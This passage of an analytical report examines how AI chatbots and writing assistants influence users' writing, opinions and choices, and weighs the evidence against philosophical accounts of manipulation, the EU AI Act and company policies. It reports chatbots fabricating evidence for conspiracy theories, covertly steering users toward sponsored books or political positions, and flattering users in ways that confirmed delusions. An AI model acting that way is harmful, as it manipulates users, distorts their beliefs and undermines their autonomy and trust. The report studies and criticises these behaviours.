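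For example, one Indian who wrote about Diwali alone described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had the assistant, wrote more about family gatherings, gifts and happiness, which would suit almost any festival. The assistant's first suggestion was always Christmas for a favourite festival and always pizza or sushi for a favourite food. Yet the share of Indians who wrote about Christmas was nearly the same with the assistant (13.9%) as without it (12.5%). The assistant seems to have changed how people described things more than what they chose.

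Corrected grammar doesn't explain the result, because the assistant reduced errors by a similar amount in both countries. The emails are stronger evidence, since they contain few obvious references to either culture. A statistical model could tell Indian from American emails 83% of the time when people wrote alone, but 60% when they had the assistant. Guessing "Indian" every time would have been right for 55% of the assisted emails.

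The evidence is weaker than the published significance tests suggest. Agarwal and colleagues compared 6,960 pairs of texts as if each pair were a separate observation, but all the pairs came from 118 people, and each text appeared in dozens of pairs. The finding that Indian writing moved further than American writing also depends on comparing two small effects, so a larger study should check it.

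The experiment also ended when people submitted their texts, so it can't show whether they wrote differently the next day without help. Evidence of lasting effects is also missing for the worry that people will start to talk like chatbots. AI-written text favours certain words and phrases, but to show that these enter people's speech, researchers would have to compare how the same people talk before and after months of use, or compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots.

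People's decisions can also converge, as they did when Conlon and Schwardmann's participants talked with an ordinary chatbot. Convergence is good when it makes answers more accurate, but on matters of taste or morality it is harder to say whether a society is better off when its members agree more.

### How readers judge people who wrote with AI

AI help with writing can change how readers see the writer. Röttger and colleagues had 10,017 British readers rate political paragraphs on 29 qualities, without telling them that AI had helped with some of the paragraphs. Writers who had AI help seemed more extreme, more confident, more optimistic and less angry. The odds that readers placed a writer in a higher category were also greater with AI help than without it, 5.3 times as high for education and 4.4 times as high for income.

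Readers' ratings of the AI versions also varied less on 22 of the 29 qualities, partly because AI changed weak writing the most. Writers whose own paragraphs made them seem relatively unconfident gained 18.3 points in apparent confidence on a 100-point scale, while those who already seemed confident gained 2.6.

This could make society fairer, since people who struggle to write would no longer make a poor impression for that reason alone. But it also makes writing less useful as evidence about the writer. An employer who can't tell a careful applicant from a careless one by their letters may judge them by something else, such as which university they attended. Röttger and colleagues add that people without access to good AI tools could then fall further behind.

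In a further experiment, 802 readers each had 20p and decided how much to entrust to the writer of a paragraph. The researchers told them that the writer would receive three times the amount entrusted and could return some of it. Readers entrusted 1.6p more to writers who had used AI. The gain was 2.5p where AI had changed readers' impressions a lot and 0.6p where it had changed them little. In another experiment, with 7,996 readers, AI versions were more persuasive than the human originals only where AI had changed impressions a lot.

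Röttger and colleagues conclude that the distortion itself produces these effects, but there may be a simpler explanation. AI changed impressions most where the original paragraph was weak, so those comparisons were between a polished text and a poor one. A skilled human editor might have had the same effect. The experiments also had readers judge strangers by one paragraph about politics, whereas readers who know a writer have much more to go on.

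### Whether small effects add up

Social scientists disagree about what this means for a whole society. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, the Oxford media researcher Felix Simon says he thinks AI is unlikely to have much effect on election results in the near future. Political views are hard to shift, persuasive messages compete for attention, and people find reasons to discount what they don't want to hear. Simon compares the current fears to the panic about Cambridge Analytica, a firm that critics accused of swaying votes in 2016 with personalised messages. Later research largely discredited the firm's methods.

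The eight-week trial supports Simon's argument about covert persuasion of users who came to a chatbot for something else. The argument is less convincing when applied to people who ask a chatbot whom to vote for in a judicial race, because they have already given the chatbot their attention and may have no firm opinion to defend.

Simon is more worried about trust. Many people expect AI to make news media, governments and political parties worse, so careless use of AI by these institutions could reduce trust in them even if it never misleads anyone. A belief that politicians rig elections with AI could also reduce trust, even if it is false.

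This is plausible, but surveys of opinion about AI are poor evidence for it. Pew found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Over the same period, distrust fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose by 20 points to 74% among Democrats. The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican, so the answers probably reflect who was in power as much as any effect of AI. A better test would be to tell a random half of readers that a newspaper or public agency had used AI, then measure all the readers' trust in that organization.

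Badouard starts from Katz and Lazarsfeld's account of influence through acquaintances, and adds that people adopt the views of those close to them because they want to belong. He contrasts this with chatbots, which may be new in that they seem human and can hold a personalised conversation over months. He imagines French people waking on 18 April 2027, the day of the first round of the presidential election, and asking a chatbot how to vote, given everything they have told it.

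A chatbot used in this way partly replaces a well-informed acquaintance. Siebelink compared Claude to a political expert chatting over coffee. A chatbot can't offer membership of a group, so on Badouard's account it should be less influential than a friend. In experiments so far, giving a chatbot personal data has added little to its persuasiveness, though no experiment has used months of private conversation.

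Millions of people may also consult the same chatbot, whereas their friends lean in different directions, which supports the case for larger effects. Suppose 10,000 voters take advice on a local race and the advice changes 2% of their votes. If they asked 10,000 different friends, many of the 200 changes would cancel out. If they all asked a chatbot that favoured one candidate, the margin would shift by 400 votes, because each changed vote takes one from one side and adds one to the other. That could decide a school board election but is very unlikely to decide a presidential one. The variety of answers that Mendès France collected suggests that chatbots don't all lean the same way either.

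Others expect the important changes to be slow and have little to do with votes. *La domination par l'IA* (Marshall, 2026) reviews a book in which Dominique Boullier asks what happens to people's ability to think, judge and create when AI and the attention economy dominate. Röttger and colleagues make a more measurable version of this argument, that small distortions could matter when people ask for writing help billions of times.

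Ordinary experiments could miss such changes because there would be no unexposed people to use as a control group. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults said they read AI summaries in search results, more than the 49% who used chatbots, and nearly everyone now reads some text that AI helped to write. If reading this text changes how a whole society writes or argues, people who avoid chatbots will change too, and comparing them with users will show little difference.

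Small effects may not accumulate. Most of the persuasion measured in experiments fades within months, people hear opposing arguments, and readers may come to expect polished prose and stop being impressed by it. Researchers can test some of these claims by comparing places that get a new tool at different times.

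## When influence on a person is wrong

Even if researchers knew exactly how far every chatbot shifts its users' opinions, they couldn't tell from that alone which shifts are wrong, because measurements only describe what happens. To conclude what people should do, they also need a value premise, which is a claim about what is good or bad, right or wrong.

### From a finding to a guideline

The experiment on sponsored books by Salvi and colleagues could support an argument like this:

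- **Finding:** When a chatbot promotes sponsored books, many more people choose one, and most people do not notice the steering.
- **Value premise:** A company should not steer its customers' choices in ways that most of them do not notice.
- **Guideline:** A company should not have its chatbot promote sponsored books in this way.

If the first two statements are true, the guideline follows. But a bookseller could accept the finding and still think that steering is wrong only when it leaves the customer worse off. The guideline would then no longer follow, even if the experiment were repeated with ten times as many people. A critic of the bookseller would have to defend the original premise, or show that customers ended up with worse books or higher prices. The experiment offers little evidence that they did.

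The value premise therefore determines which findings matter. Someone who proposes a remedy, such as "Sponsored" labels, also needs evidence that the remedy works.

### Persuasion, coercion and deception

Many value premises about influence depend on the kind of influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe rational persuasion as offering people reasons they can evaluate. Coercion restricts someone's options until only one is reasonable, and deception plants a false belief. For example, if a woman wants to cancel her chatbot subscription, the company could persuade her to stay by pointing out a feature she would miss, coerce her by threatening to publish her conversations, or deceive her by inventing a cancellation fee.

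Now suppose the chatbot writes that it will be lonely without her. This may be deceptive too, but it could influence her even if she knows a program can't be lonely. Many people would call it manipulation. According to *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; revised by Robert Noggle, 2026), philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion but disagree about what defines it.

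### Four accounts of manipulation

One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked the way people imagine. Taken literally, this account covers almost nothing a chatbot does, since users read its words and think about them. A looser version counts any influence that isn't rational as manipulation, but that would include dressing up for a job interview and graphic warnings about smoking.

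Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. Klenk objects in *(Online) Manipulation* that some manipulation is open. In an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, a man competes for promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her and keeps offering her drinks, making no secret of his aim, until she relapses.

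Klenk adds that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is, because a trick the victim sees through no longer counts. This could encourage governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. Susser et al. do count such a trick as attempted manipulation, but that doesn't fully address the case of the colleague, who could see what the man was doing and relapsed anyway.

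Joel Rudinow's 1978 paper "Manipulation" defines manipulation as influencing someone through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This covers the colleague and probably the lonely chatbot. But the definition doesn't explain what deception and playing on a weakness have in common. Applying it also requires a view of what counts as a weakness. Wanting other people's approval, for example, makes someone easier to flatter but can also make them considerate.

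Klenk's own account is that manipulators are indifferent to reasons. They want someone to do, think or feel something, and they choose a method without caring whether it shows that person reasons to do so. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt similarly described bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth. Klenk's account is broader, since it also covers people who say true things only because doing so gets the result they want. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) discusses another of Gorin's examples, a politician who gives voters good arguments only because she expects the arguments to win her the election.

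This account counts a lot of harmless behaviour as manipulation, such as distracting a toddler to get her into her coat. Klenk accepts this and uses "manipulation" as a neutral term that leaves open whether the behaviour is wrong.

### Harm and autonomy

Manipulation is often wrong because it harms people, but people also object to being manipulated for their own good. Many philosophers therefore appeal to autonomy, the ability to make one's own decisions for reasons one recognises and endorses. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation damages the process of deciding, so it does some harm even when the person ends up better off. They accept that a large benefit, such as saving a life, can outweigh this harm. Philosophers call such a wrong "pro tanto", meaning there is always a moral reason against it but not always a decisive one.

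Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, examine the argument that online technologies undermine autonomy because they manipulate people and manipulation undermines autonomy. They reject the claim that manipulation always does so. In their example, an app helps a woman called Cordula to question social conventions and live by her own goals. She drops several old friends, trains for a triathlon and fully endorses her new life, yet the app seems to have too much power over her. If she is both autonomous and manipulated, researchers who find manipulation still need separate evidence that it undermines autonomy.

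The example isn't entirely convincing. Cordula chose the app, and it helps her think about her reasons, so on Klenk's own account it may not be manipulating her. But Klenk and Hancock are right that claims about lost autonomy need evidence. Most chatbot experiments measure whether people changed their minds, not whether they endorse how it happened. Salvi and colleagues came closer to measuring endorsement when they revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again.

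### True but selected facts

In the British political experiments, chatbots were most persuasive when instructed to supply plenty of facts. A chatbot could give only accurate facts that all support the same side, without bypassing anyone's reason. *Sophistry on steroids?* (McKenna, 2025) discusses the philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas's definition of rational persuasion as intentionally changing someone's attitude only by giving them reasons that they recognise as reasons. The one-sided chatbot seems to meet this definition, yet its users may end up with a distorted picture of the issue. In a separate article, Mitchell argues that choosing who sees which arguments can mislead an audience even if the communicator uses only rational persuasion.

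The selection of facts is hidden. A lawyer also presents one side, but everyone in court knows this and the other side can reply. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax proposal probably expects a fair summary. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. On that view, it could be acceptable for a chatbot to present the same facts if it said it was campaigning for the proposal.

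Klenk's account is stricter. In some of the British experiments, the system picked whichever reply a second model predicted would shift opinion most. Klenk would count such replies as manipulative even if they were true and balanced, because the system did not choose them to show users their reasons. Selecting only for persuasion does nothing to screen out falsehoods that persuade better, and in those experiments it slightly reduced accuracy. That supports the stricter account, though it seems harsh if users would have read the same good arguments anyway.

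### Flattery that nobody intended

A sycophantic chatbot is harder to judge because its developers may not have meant it to flatter users. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, so unintended flattery doesn't count under their definition. In later work, Klenk considers what a system's outputs are for, so a reply that exists because it wins approval could count as manipulative even if nobody intended it to be.

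The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another option, which is to call a system manipulative if its designers took too little care to prevent manipulation. This is useful in practice because it identifies people who could fix the problem and allows for different degrees of blame. A company is careless if it fails to notice that its chatbot flatters users, but it is more to blame if it notices and keeps the flattery because users come back, since it is then exploiting a weakness.

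Some flattery is harmless. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is "not even typically bad", partly because it helps people get past awkwardness and misunderstandings. Telling a nervous host that the soup was delicious may be kinder than giving an honest review. But if the man who skipped his sister's birthday dinner really wants to know whether he was wrong, a flattering answer misleads him and may also deprive his sister of an apology. Accounts of manipulation focus on the person who receives the message, so they can easily leave out harm to other people.

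### Covert persuasion that barely works

In the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, hidden instructions to argue about basic income shifted attitudes by only 0.034 SD. People who judge actions by their outcomes will ask how many users changed their minds and whether the change was good. If a company did the same to 10 million users and support rose by one percentage point, 100,000 more of them would support basic income. But the true effect may be close to zero. In that case, their main objections would be the risk the company took and the loss of trust if users found out. If basic income would be good for the country, a larger effect could even count in the company's favour.

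Susser and colleagues locate the harm in the hidden steering itself, so they can object to it however small the effect. But their definition doesn't cover failed attempts. Many people in the covert group never came across the topic, so a company that ran the same scheme would only have tried to manipulate users like them. Condemning that requires the further premise that trying to manipulate someone is wrong. Most people accept this in other settings. A doctor who takes a drug company's money to slip its products into consultations betrays her patients even if they all ignore her recommendations. Klenk's account covers failed attempts because it defines manipulation by what the manipulator does.

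If hidden steering is wrong in itself, its small effect does not excuse it, but the size of the effect is still relevant to how much effort governments should put into preventing it.

### Whether AI persuasion is a special problem

Philosophers have been suspicious of skilled persuaders since Plato. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, argue that AI changes the problem by making personalised persuasion cheap enough to reach millions of people at once. They expect power to shift towards whoever has the money, data and technical expertise. McKenna is more concerned about the quantity of AI-written arguments than their quality. A few companies could produce so many that they dominate what McKenna calls the "marketplace of arguments", the supply of arguments a society uses to discuss its problems. Even companies with good intentions would then have too much say over which arguments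 people hear.

One reply is that people have learned to be wary from always having to deal with propagandists and advertisers. McKenna partly agrees, citing Hugo Mercier's work on how people watch for signs that someone is untrustworthy. He also doubts that AI will ever be much more persuasive than humans. The chatbots' win over elite debaters in 2026 weakens this reply. It also supports McKenna's worry about quantity, because the chatbots won largely by writing more.

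*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and argues that it may not become reliably truthful. If so, AI could argue for false conclusions as convincingly as for true ones, and people would no longer have much reason to believe a conclusion because they found the argument for it convincing. They would then have grounds to doubt good arguments as well as bad ones.

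Scale and concentration are complicated to assess. Chatbots get few natural openings to argue about politics, and small groups can build persuasive chatbots too, but the largest companies have hundreds of millions of users.

Accountability may be the clearest difference. A campaign that relies on canvassers has to find people willing to deliver its message, and any of them can quit or talk to a journalist. Burtell and Woodside point out that persuasive AI could remove nearly all humans from this process. A canvasser who lies may also lose their job or reputation. A chatbot has neither, so responsibility falls on the company, and outsiders can't hold it to account unless they can find out how it trained and instructed the chatbot.

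### Persuading people of what is true

Some persuasion seems clearly good, such as a chatbot talking someone out of a conspiracy theory. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) proposes further research on this use. A father who wrongly believes that a vaccine contains a microchip may refuse it for his child, though he would accept it if he knew the facts. Correcting him with evidence can therefore support his autonomy as well as his child's health.

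Debunking seems to work even when people know the chatbot's aim. This makes a common defence of covert persuasion for a good cause, that it wouldn't work if done openly, look weak in this case.

The main objection is that someone has to decide what is true. McKenna imagines health officials using persuasive AI to promote a new vaccine. Even if everyone agreed that such tools should argue only for true conclusions, people who doubted the vaccine would deny that the officials' chatbot did. People would then argue about the chatbot as well. Good intentions would not settle the dispute, since people on both sides usually believe they have them. Nor has someone who still refuses the vaccine necessarily been manipulated.

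This objection is more serious for some beliefs than for others. The evidence that astronauts landed on the Moon does not depend on anyone's politics, but evidence alone can't settle whether a vaccine should be compulsory, because that depends partly on how to weigh a rare side effect against the protection of other people. A chatbot could correct factual errors and leave the weighing to the user, although someone would still have to choose which errors to correct. Voters can remove a government whose health agency openly runs a vaccine chatbot, but they have no such power over a company that quietly trains a general-purpose chatbot to make the same arguments.

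## Laws and company policies compared with the findings

The broadest legal ban on manipulation by AI is Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later the European Commission, the EU's executive body, adopted guidelines on how it interprets the ban. The guidelines are not binding (European Audiovisual Observatory, *Prohibited AI practices*), so a court could interpret the article differently.

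### What the EU ban requires

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists the conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply. Someone must have placed an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it. The system must deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The distortion must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

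Most of the experiments would not break this law. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the Act exempts research and testing before a product's release, except for tests in the real world. It is more useful to ask whether a company would break the law if it did to its customers what the researchers did to their participants.

According to the guidelines, manipulative techniques exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situations that make people easier to influence, and deceptive techniques impair people's free choice in ways they don't notice or can't resist. These descriptions would probably cover the chatbots that invented evidence for conspiracy theories, and the bookshop chatbot that promoted sponsored titles and was instructed to hide this. The case of the chatbot that covertly argued for or against basic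 income is less clear. Its operator could say that it only offered people reasons, and the guidelines allow "lawful persuasion". But the guidelines connect lawful persuasion with openness, and this chatbot's instruction to persuade was hidden.

Sycophancy is harder to classify. The guidelines apply the ban even when nobody intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully", unless the effect was incidental and the company took appropriate preventive measures. A company that knew its chatbot flattered people and did nothing would therefore be in a weaker position than one that had tried to reduce the flattery. The guidelines also make an exception for hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce by mistake, if the provider has warned users about them. This exception might excuse many of the false claims in the political experiments, which seem to have been a by-product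 of asking for lots of facts, but it would be a poor defence if a chatbot had been allowed to make facts up.

### Proving distortion and harm

Randomised experiments are well suited to showing that people would otherwise have decided differently. In the bookshop experiment, one chatbot promoted sponsored books and another described them neutrally. The difference in results implies that, allowing for chance, promotion changed the choice of at least 34 people in every 100. The eight-week trial would probably not meet the guidelines' requirement of a substantial impact, because covert persuasion raised support for a hypothetical ballot proposal by only one percentage point.

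The technique must both change people's decisions and impair their ability to make informed ones. Persuasive chatbots raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but some of those who signed may have been better informed than before. Few experiments have measured this kind of impairment.

A regulator may not have to show that a chatbot influenced particular customers. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the AI Act's concept of material distortion resembles the one in EU consumer law, where it is enough to show that a practice is likely to influence an average consumer's purchase. An experiment on a similar chatbot could be good evidence of that. Consumer law may suit hidden advertising better than the AI Act does, because it doesn't require significant harm, which an unwanted e-book is unlikely to cause.

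Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and on how vulnerable the people affected are. Cumulative effects count, so many small losses might add up. But a vote changed by a covert chatbot doesn't fit easily into any of the three categories. The Future of Privacy Forum makes a similar point about automated profiling for political targeting, which could significantly affect citizens without causing significant harm in the Act's sense. Most experiments on chatbot persuasion concern politics, where this ban offers the least protection.

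The clinical cases involve psychosis and self-harm, which are plainly significant, but hospital notes and chat logs can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Researchers have good evidence of causation for mild outcomes but poor evidence for severe ones. Still, a plausible link is a lower standard than scientists usually demand, so a regulator could combine experiments in which validation made people more certain with logs in which the same chatbot confirmed a patient's delusions.

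Article 5(1)(b) separately prohibits AI systems from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or socio-economic situation. This ban also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. The 13-year-old in London whose chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers would be covered because of her age. Loneliness is not a listed vulnerability, so an adult who is vulnerable only because of loneliness would have to rely on the more general ban.

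### Duties to assess risks and disclose AI

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, addresses influence before anyone has been harmed. Its safety chapter lists "harmful manipulation" among four risks that makers of the most capable models must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The definition covers strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-level decision-makers. Because it includes beliefs, unlike Article 5, opinion experiments are directly relevant. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed while Meta refused. The AI Act's own duties apply whether or not a company signs, and under the Act the Commission's power to enforce them was scheduled to begin in August 2026.

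California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. They must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. People injured by a violation can sue.

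Like other AI labels, the identity notice is unlikely to make companion chatbots much less influential, because users usually know they are talking to an AI and may grow attached anyway. The suicide procedure addresses a better-documented problem, since the chatbots in Moore and colleagues' logs often failed to discourage self-harm or point users to outside help.

### What companies promise

OpenAI's public Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026, sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the values behind the revision include honesty, transparency and human agency (strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves).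 Under the Model Spec, models should approach questions objectively by default. They may argue from a particular perspective if a user or developer explicitly asks, but should not guess that someone wants this. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) connects this rule with growing criticism of chatbots that flatter their users. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

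The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), was unusually specific about steering. It prohibited the model from pursuing "an agenda of its own" through manipulation, concealed facts or selective emphasis. Businesses that build chatbots on OpenAI's model might have agendas too, so the 2025 text told the model not to apply their instructions quietly if that would mislead the user, except when the instructions were marked as confidential. It was stricter about ChatGPT, where it barred other companies from introducing biases that undermined users' ability to form informed opinions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, though many of the new examples seemed too easy to teach a model how to handle difficult cases.

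Anthropic trains Claude to follow a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version allows Claude to influence people by legitimate means, such as evidence and relevant appeals to emotion, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, that counts as a warning sign. Claude must also not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The honesty rules apply only to sincere statements, so a one-sided persuasive essay that a user requests doesn't count as a lie.

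Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. These priorities concern control of AI more than its effect on users' opinions. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

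Companies also have rules for their customers. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) bans political advertisements on its platform, along with large-scale campaign messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. It still allows campaigns to use its tools for planning, translation and everyday writing. The ban would rule out large-scale campaigning with chatbots like those in the American election experiment. It is less clear whether it covers messages about a general policy such as basic income, which in the eight-week trial was not part of any party's campaign or on any ballot.

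### The tests behind the promises

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports results for two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Test | What the model should do | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from across the political spectrum | Respond with equal depth and quality | 95% | 96% |
| 300 harmful and 300 legitimate election requests | Refuse the harmful ones and help with the others | 100% | 99.8% |
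| Simulated influence operations over several turns | Respond appropriately to attempts at manipulating the public | 94% | 90% |
| Over 600 questions about the US midterms | Search the web for current information | 92% | 95% |

A score of 99.8% on the second test means about one bad response in 600. The results for influence operations are less reassuring, because someone running a real operation can rephrase a request and try again. Anthropic also tested whether models could run such an operation without human prompting. Its latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards in place, but Opus 4.7 and the more powerful Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks without them.

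OpenAI's election policy mentions a political bias test but gives no scores. The test, which the company had described in October 2025, used about 500 neutral and slanted questions on 100 topics. A language model graded the answers for signs of bias such as one-sided coverage or personal opinions.

All these tests grade what the model writes without measuring whether users' beliefs or choices change. In the experiments, those changes were hard to predict from the text alone. For example, the versions that taught people the most in the petition experiments did not get the most signatures. A grader who sees one answer at a time could also fail to notice that a chatbot says something slightly favourable about the same policy every few weeks.

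Companies differ on whether their frameworks for severe risks cover persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks and said it would handle it through the Model Spec and its usage policies. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers risks to national security and large-scale public safety and leaves other risks to its broader policies. OpenAI has signed the EU code, so it has agreed to assess manipulation as a systemic risk in Europe even though its own framework no longer tracks it.

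### Six guidelines and the evidence for them

Many of these laws and policies rest on a few simple guidelines. The table compares six of them with the experiments and records.

| Guideline | Finding in favour | Finding against, or a limit | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay accurate even when arguing a side | An instruction to be truthful cut GPT-4o's promotion of conspiracy theories from 11.9 points to 4.6 | Selected true facts still misled people, and false claims added nothing to political persuasion | Whether the instruction holds up over weeks of conversation |
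| Have no hidden persuasive aim | A chatbot told to hide its steering got 41% to choose sponsored books, and few people noticed | Eight weeks of hidden instructions moved political attitudes by only 0.034 SD | Years of use, or a slant across hundreds of topics |
| Tell people they are talking to an AI | A chatbot changed COVID-19 conspiracy beliefs less when people knew it was an AI (7 points compared with 13) | The belief change it reduced was a correction, and AI labels made no difference to political messages | Labels that people see every day |
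| Limit flattery | After sycophantic advice, people felt more in the right and less willing to make amends than after criticism | An ordinary, mildly sycophantic chatbot brought opposing choices closer together | Whether less flattery protects people who are developing delusions |
| Be even-handed in politics | Models told to take a side moved attitudes by over 10 points more than uninstructed ones | The uninstructed models had no detectable effect, so there may be little left to gain | Whether a better even-handedness score means less influence on users |
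| Allow outside audits of answers | Users seldom noticed biased suggestions or promoted books themselves | Checking claims one at a time misses selective use of facts | Whether audits change how companies train their models |

A rule requiring chatbots to be accurate would leave people with fewer false beliefs even if it did nothing to reduce persuasion, so the case for such a rule does not depend on how much false claims add to persuasion.

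The evidence supports the rule against hidden aims less strongly in politics than in shopping, where people often follow the recommendations they ask for. A company could cite the eight-week trial to argue that hidden political instructions are nearly harmless, but this would not answer people who think covert steering is wrong in itself.

Training can also undermine a written rule against flattery. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* traces the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

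Companies can measure whether a rule against sycophancy is working, and they sometimes publish unflattering results. Willison, a software developer, quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, though the rate was generally lower. An average across all topics would have hidden these two exceptions. Users are also unlikely to come across a fact that proves the chatbot wrong on these topics.

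### Whether the rules would block useful corrections

A strict ban on changing people's minds would stop chatbots from talking people out of conspiracy theories. Existing rules mostly avoid this problem. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec told the model to rely on evidence for factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, and to present different perspectives without taking a stance on moral ones, such as euthanasia. The EU guidelines don't prohibit transparent and accurate persuasion, so a health agency could run a chatbot that openly argues for vaccination.

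Personal decisions are harder cases. The revised Model Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but should leave the decision to them. That seems a reasonable compromise, and it is close to what critics of sycophancy want. But people who are losing touch with reality may take "it's your decision" as encouragement. The 2025 version had a separate rule against encouraging delusions or mania, which suggests that OpenAI did not think respecting users' choices was enough for them.

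### Two ideas of political neutrality

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they favour balance, but define it differently. Anthropic trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, models were to give each view attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how much evidence supports it.

The difference matters when a user asks, for example, whether tax cuts pay for themselves, which most academic economists deny. A chatbot following a rule of equal depth might give each side three paragraphs, while one following a rule of proportion might give the economists three and the other side one. Supporters of the tax cuts could call the second answer biased, and economists could call the first misleading. An experiment could show which rule leaves readers with more accurate beliefs about what economists think, but it could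 not settle which rule to adopt.

OpenAI concedes that neutrality may be controversial, because the model may stay neutral on matters that some people find morally wrong. It also limits that neutrality. The 2025 version told the model to say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Hardly anyone would object to those examples, but OpenAI decides what the limits are for ChatGPT. Publishing the rule at least lets people argue about it, which they can't do with an unpublished system prompt.

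### Who can check the companies

Outsiders can test a model by sending it questions. *SpecEval* (2025) did this with 16 models from six companies and compared their answers with each company's published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed its rules 79% of the time on average, but did worse on important ones such as avoiding political manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's constitution. The two figures can't be used to rank the companies, because a model with easier rules would score higher. For the main scores, each company's own model also judged the answers, so a model and its judge could share a blind spot.

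Question-and-answer audits can miss influence that depends on the product people use. Anthropic adds instructions on political neutrality to every conversation on its Claude.ai website, so a test of the underlying model without them would examine something slightly different from what the site's users get. A company could also add instructions that made its chatbot less neutral. Auditors with new accounts also wouldn't see what a chatbot says to someone after months of stored conversations.

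Access to real conversations would help a lot. In the eight-week trial, the covert chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. An auditor who read 100 of them at random would have a

1 − 0.966¹⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

chance of finding at least one mention. A single mention would prove nothing, since people do ask about basic income. But in the trial's other groups, under 1% of people ever heard the chatbot argue the assigned side, so a few thousand conversations would probably reveal the pattern. Without knowing the topic in advance, the auditor would need many more, and would have to correct for searching through hundreds of topics.

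Companies have a good reason not to hand over such records, which describe people's illnesses, quarrels and voting plans. Anthropic lets outside researchers run studies with its Insights tool and has published its even-handedness test so that others can run it. It also works with organisations including the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, to review how its models handle political and other speech. These steps are useful, but Anthropic decides who gets access and could stop granting it. A regulator applying Article 5 would need access that didn't depend on the consent of the company under investigation.
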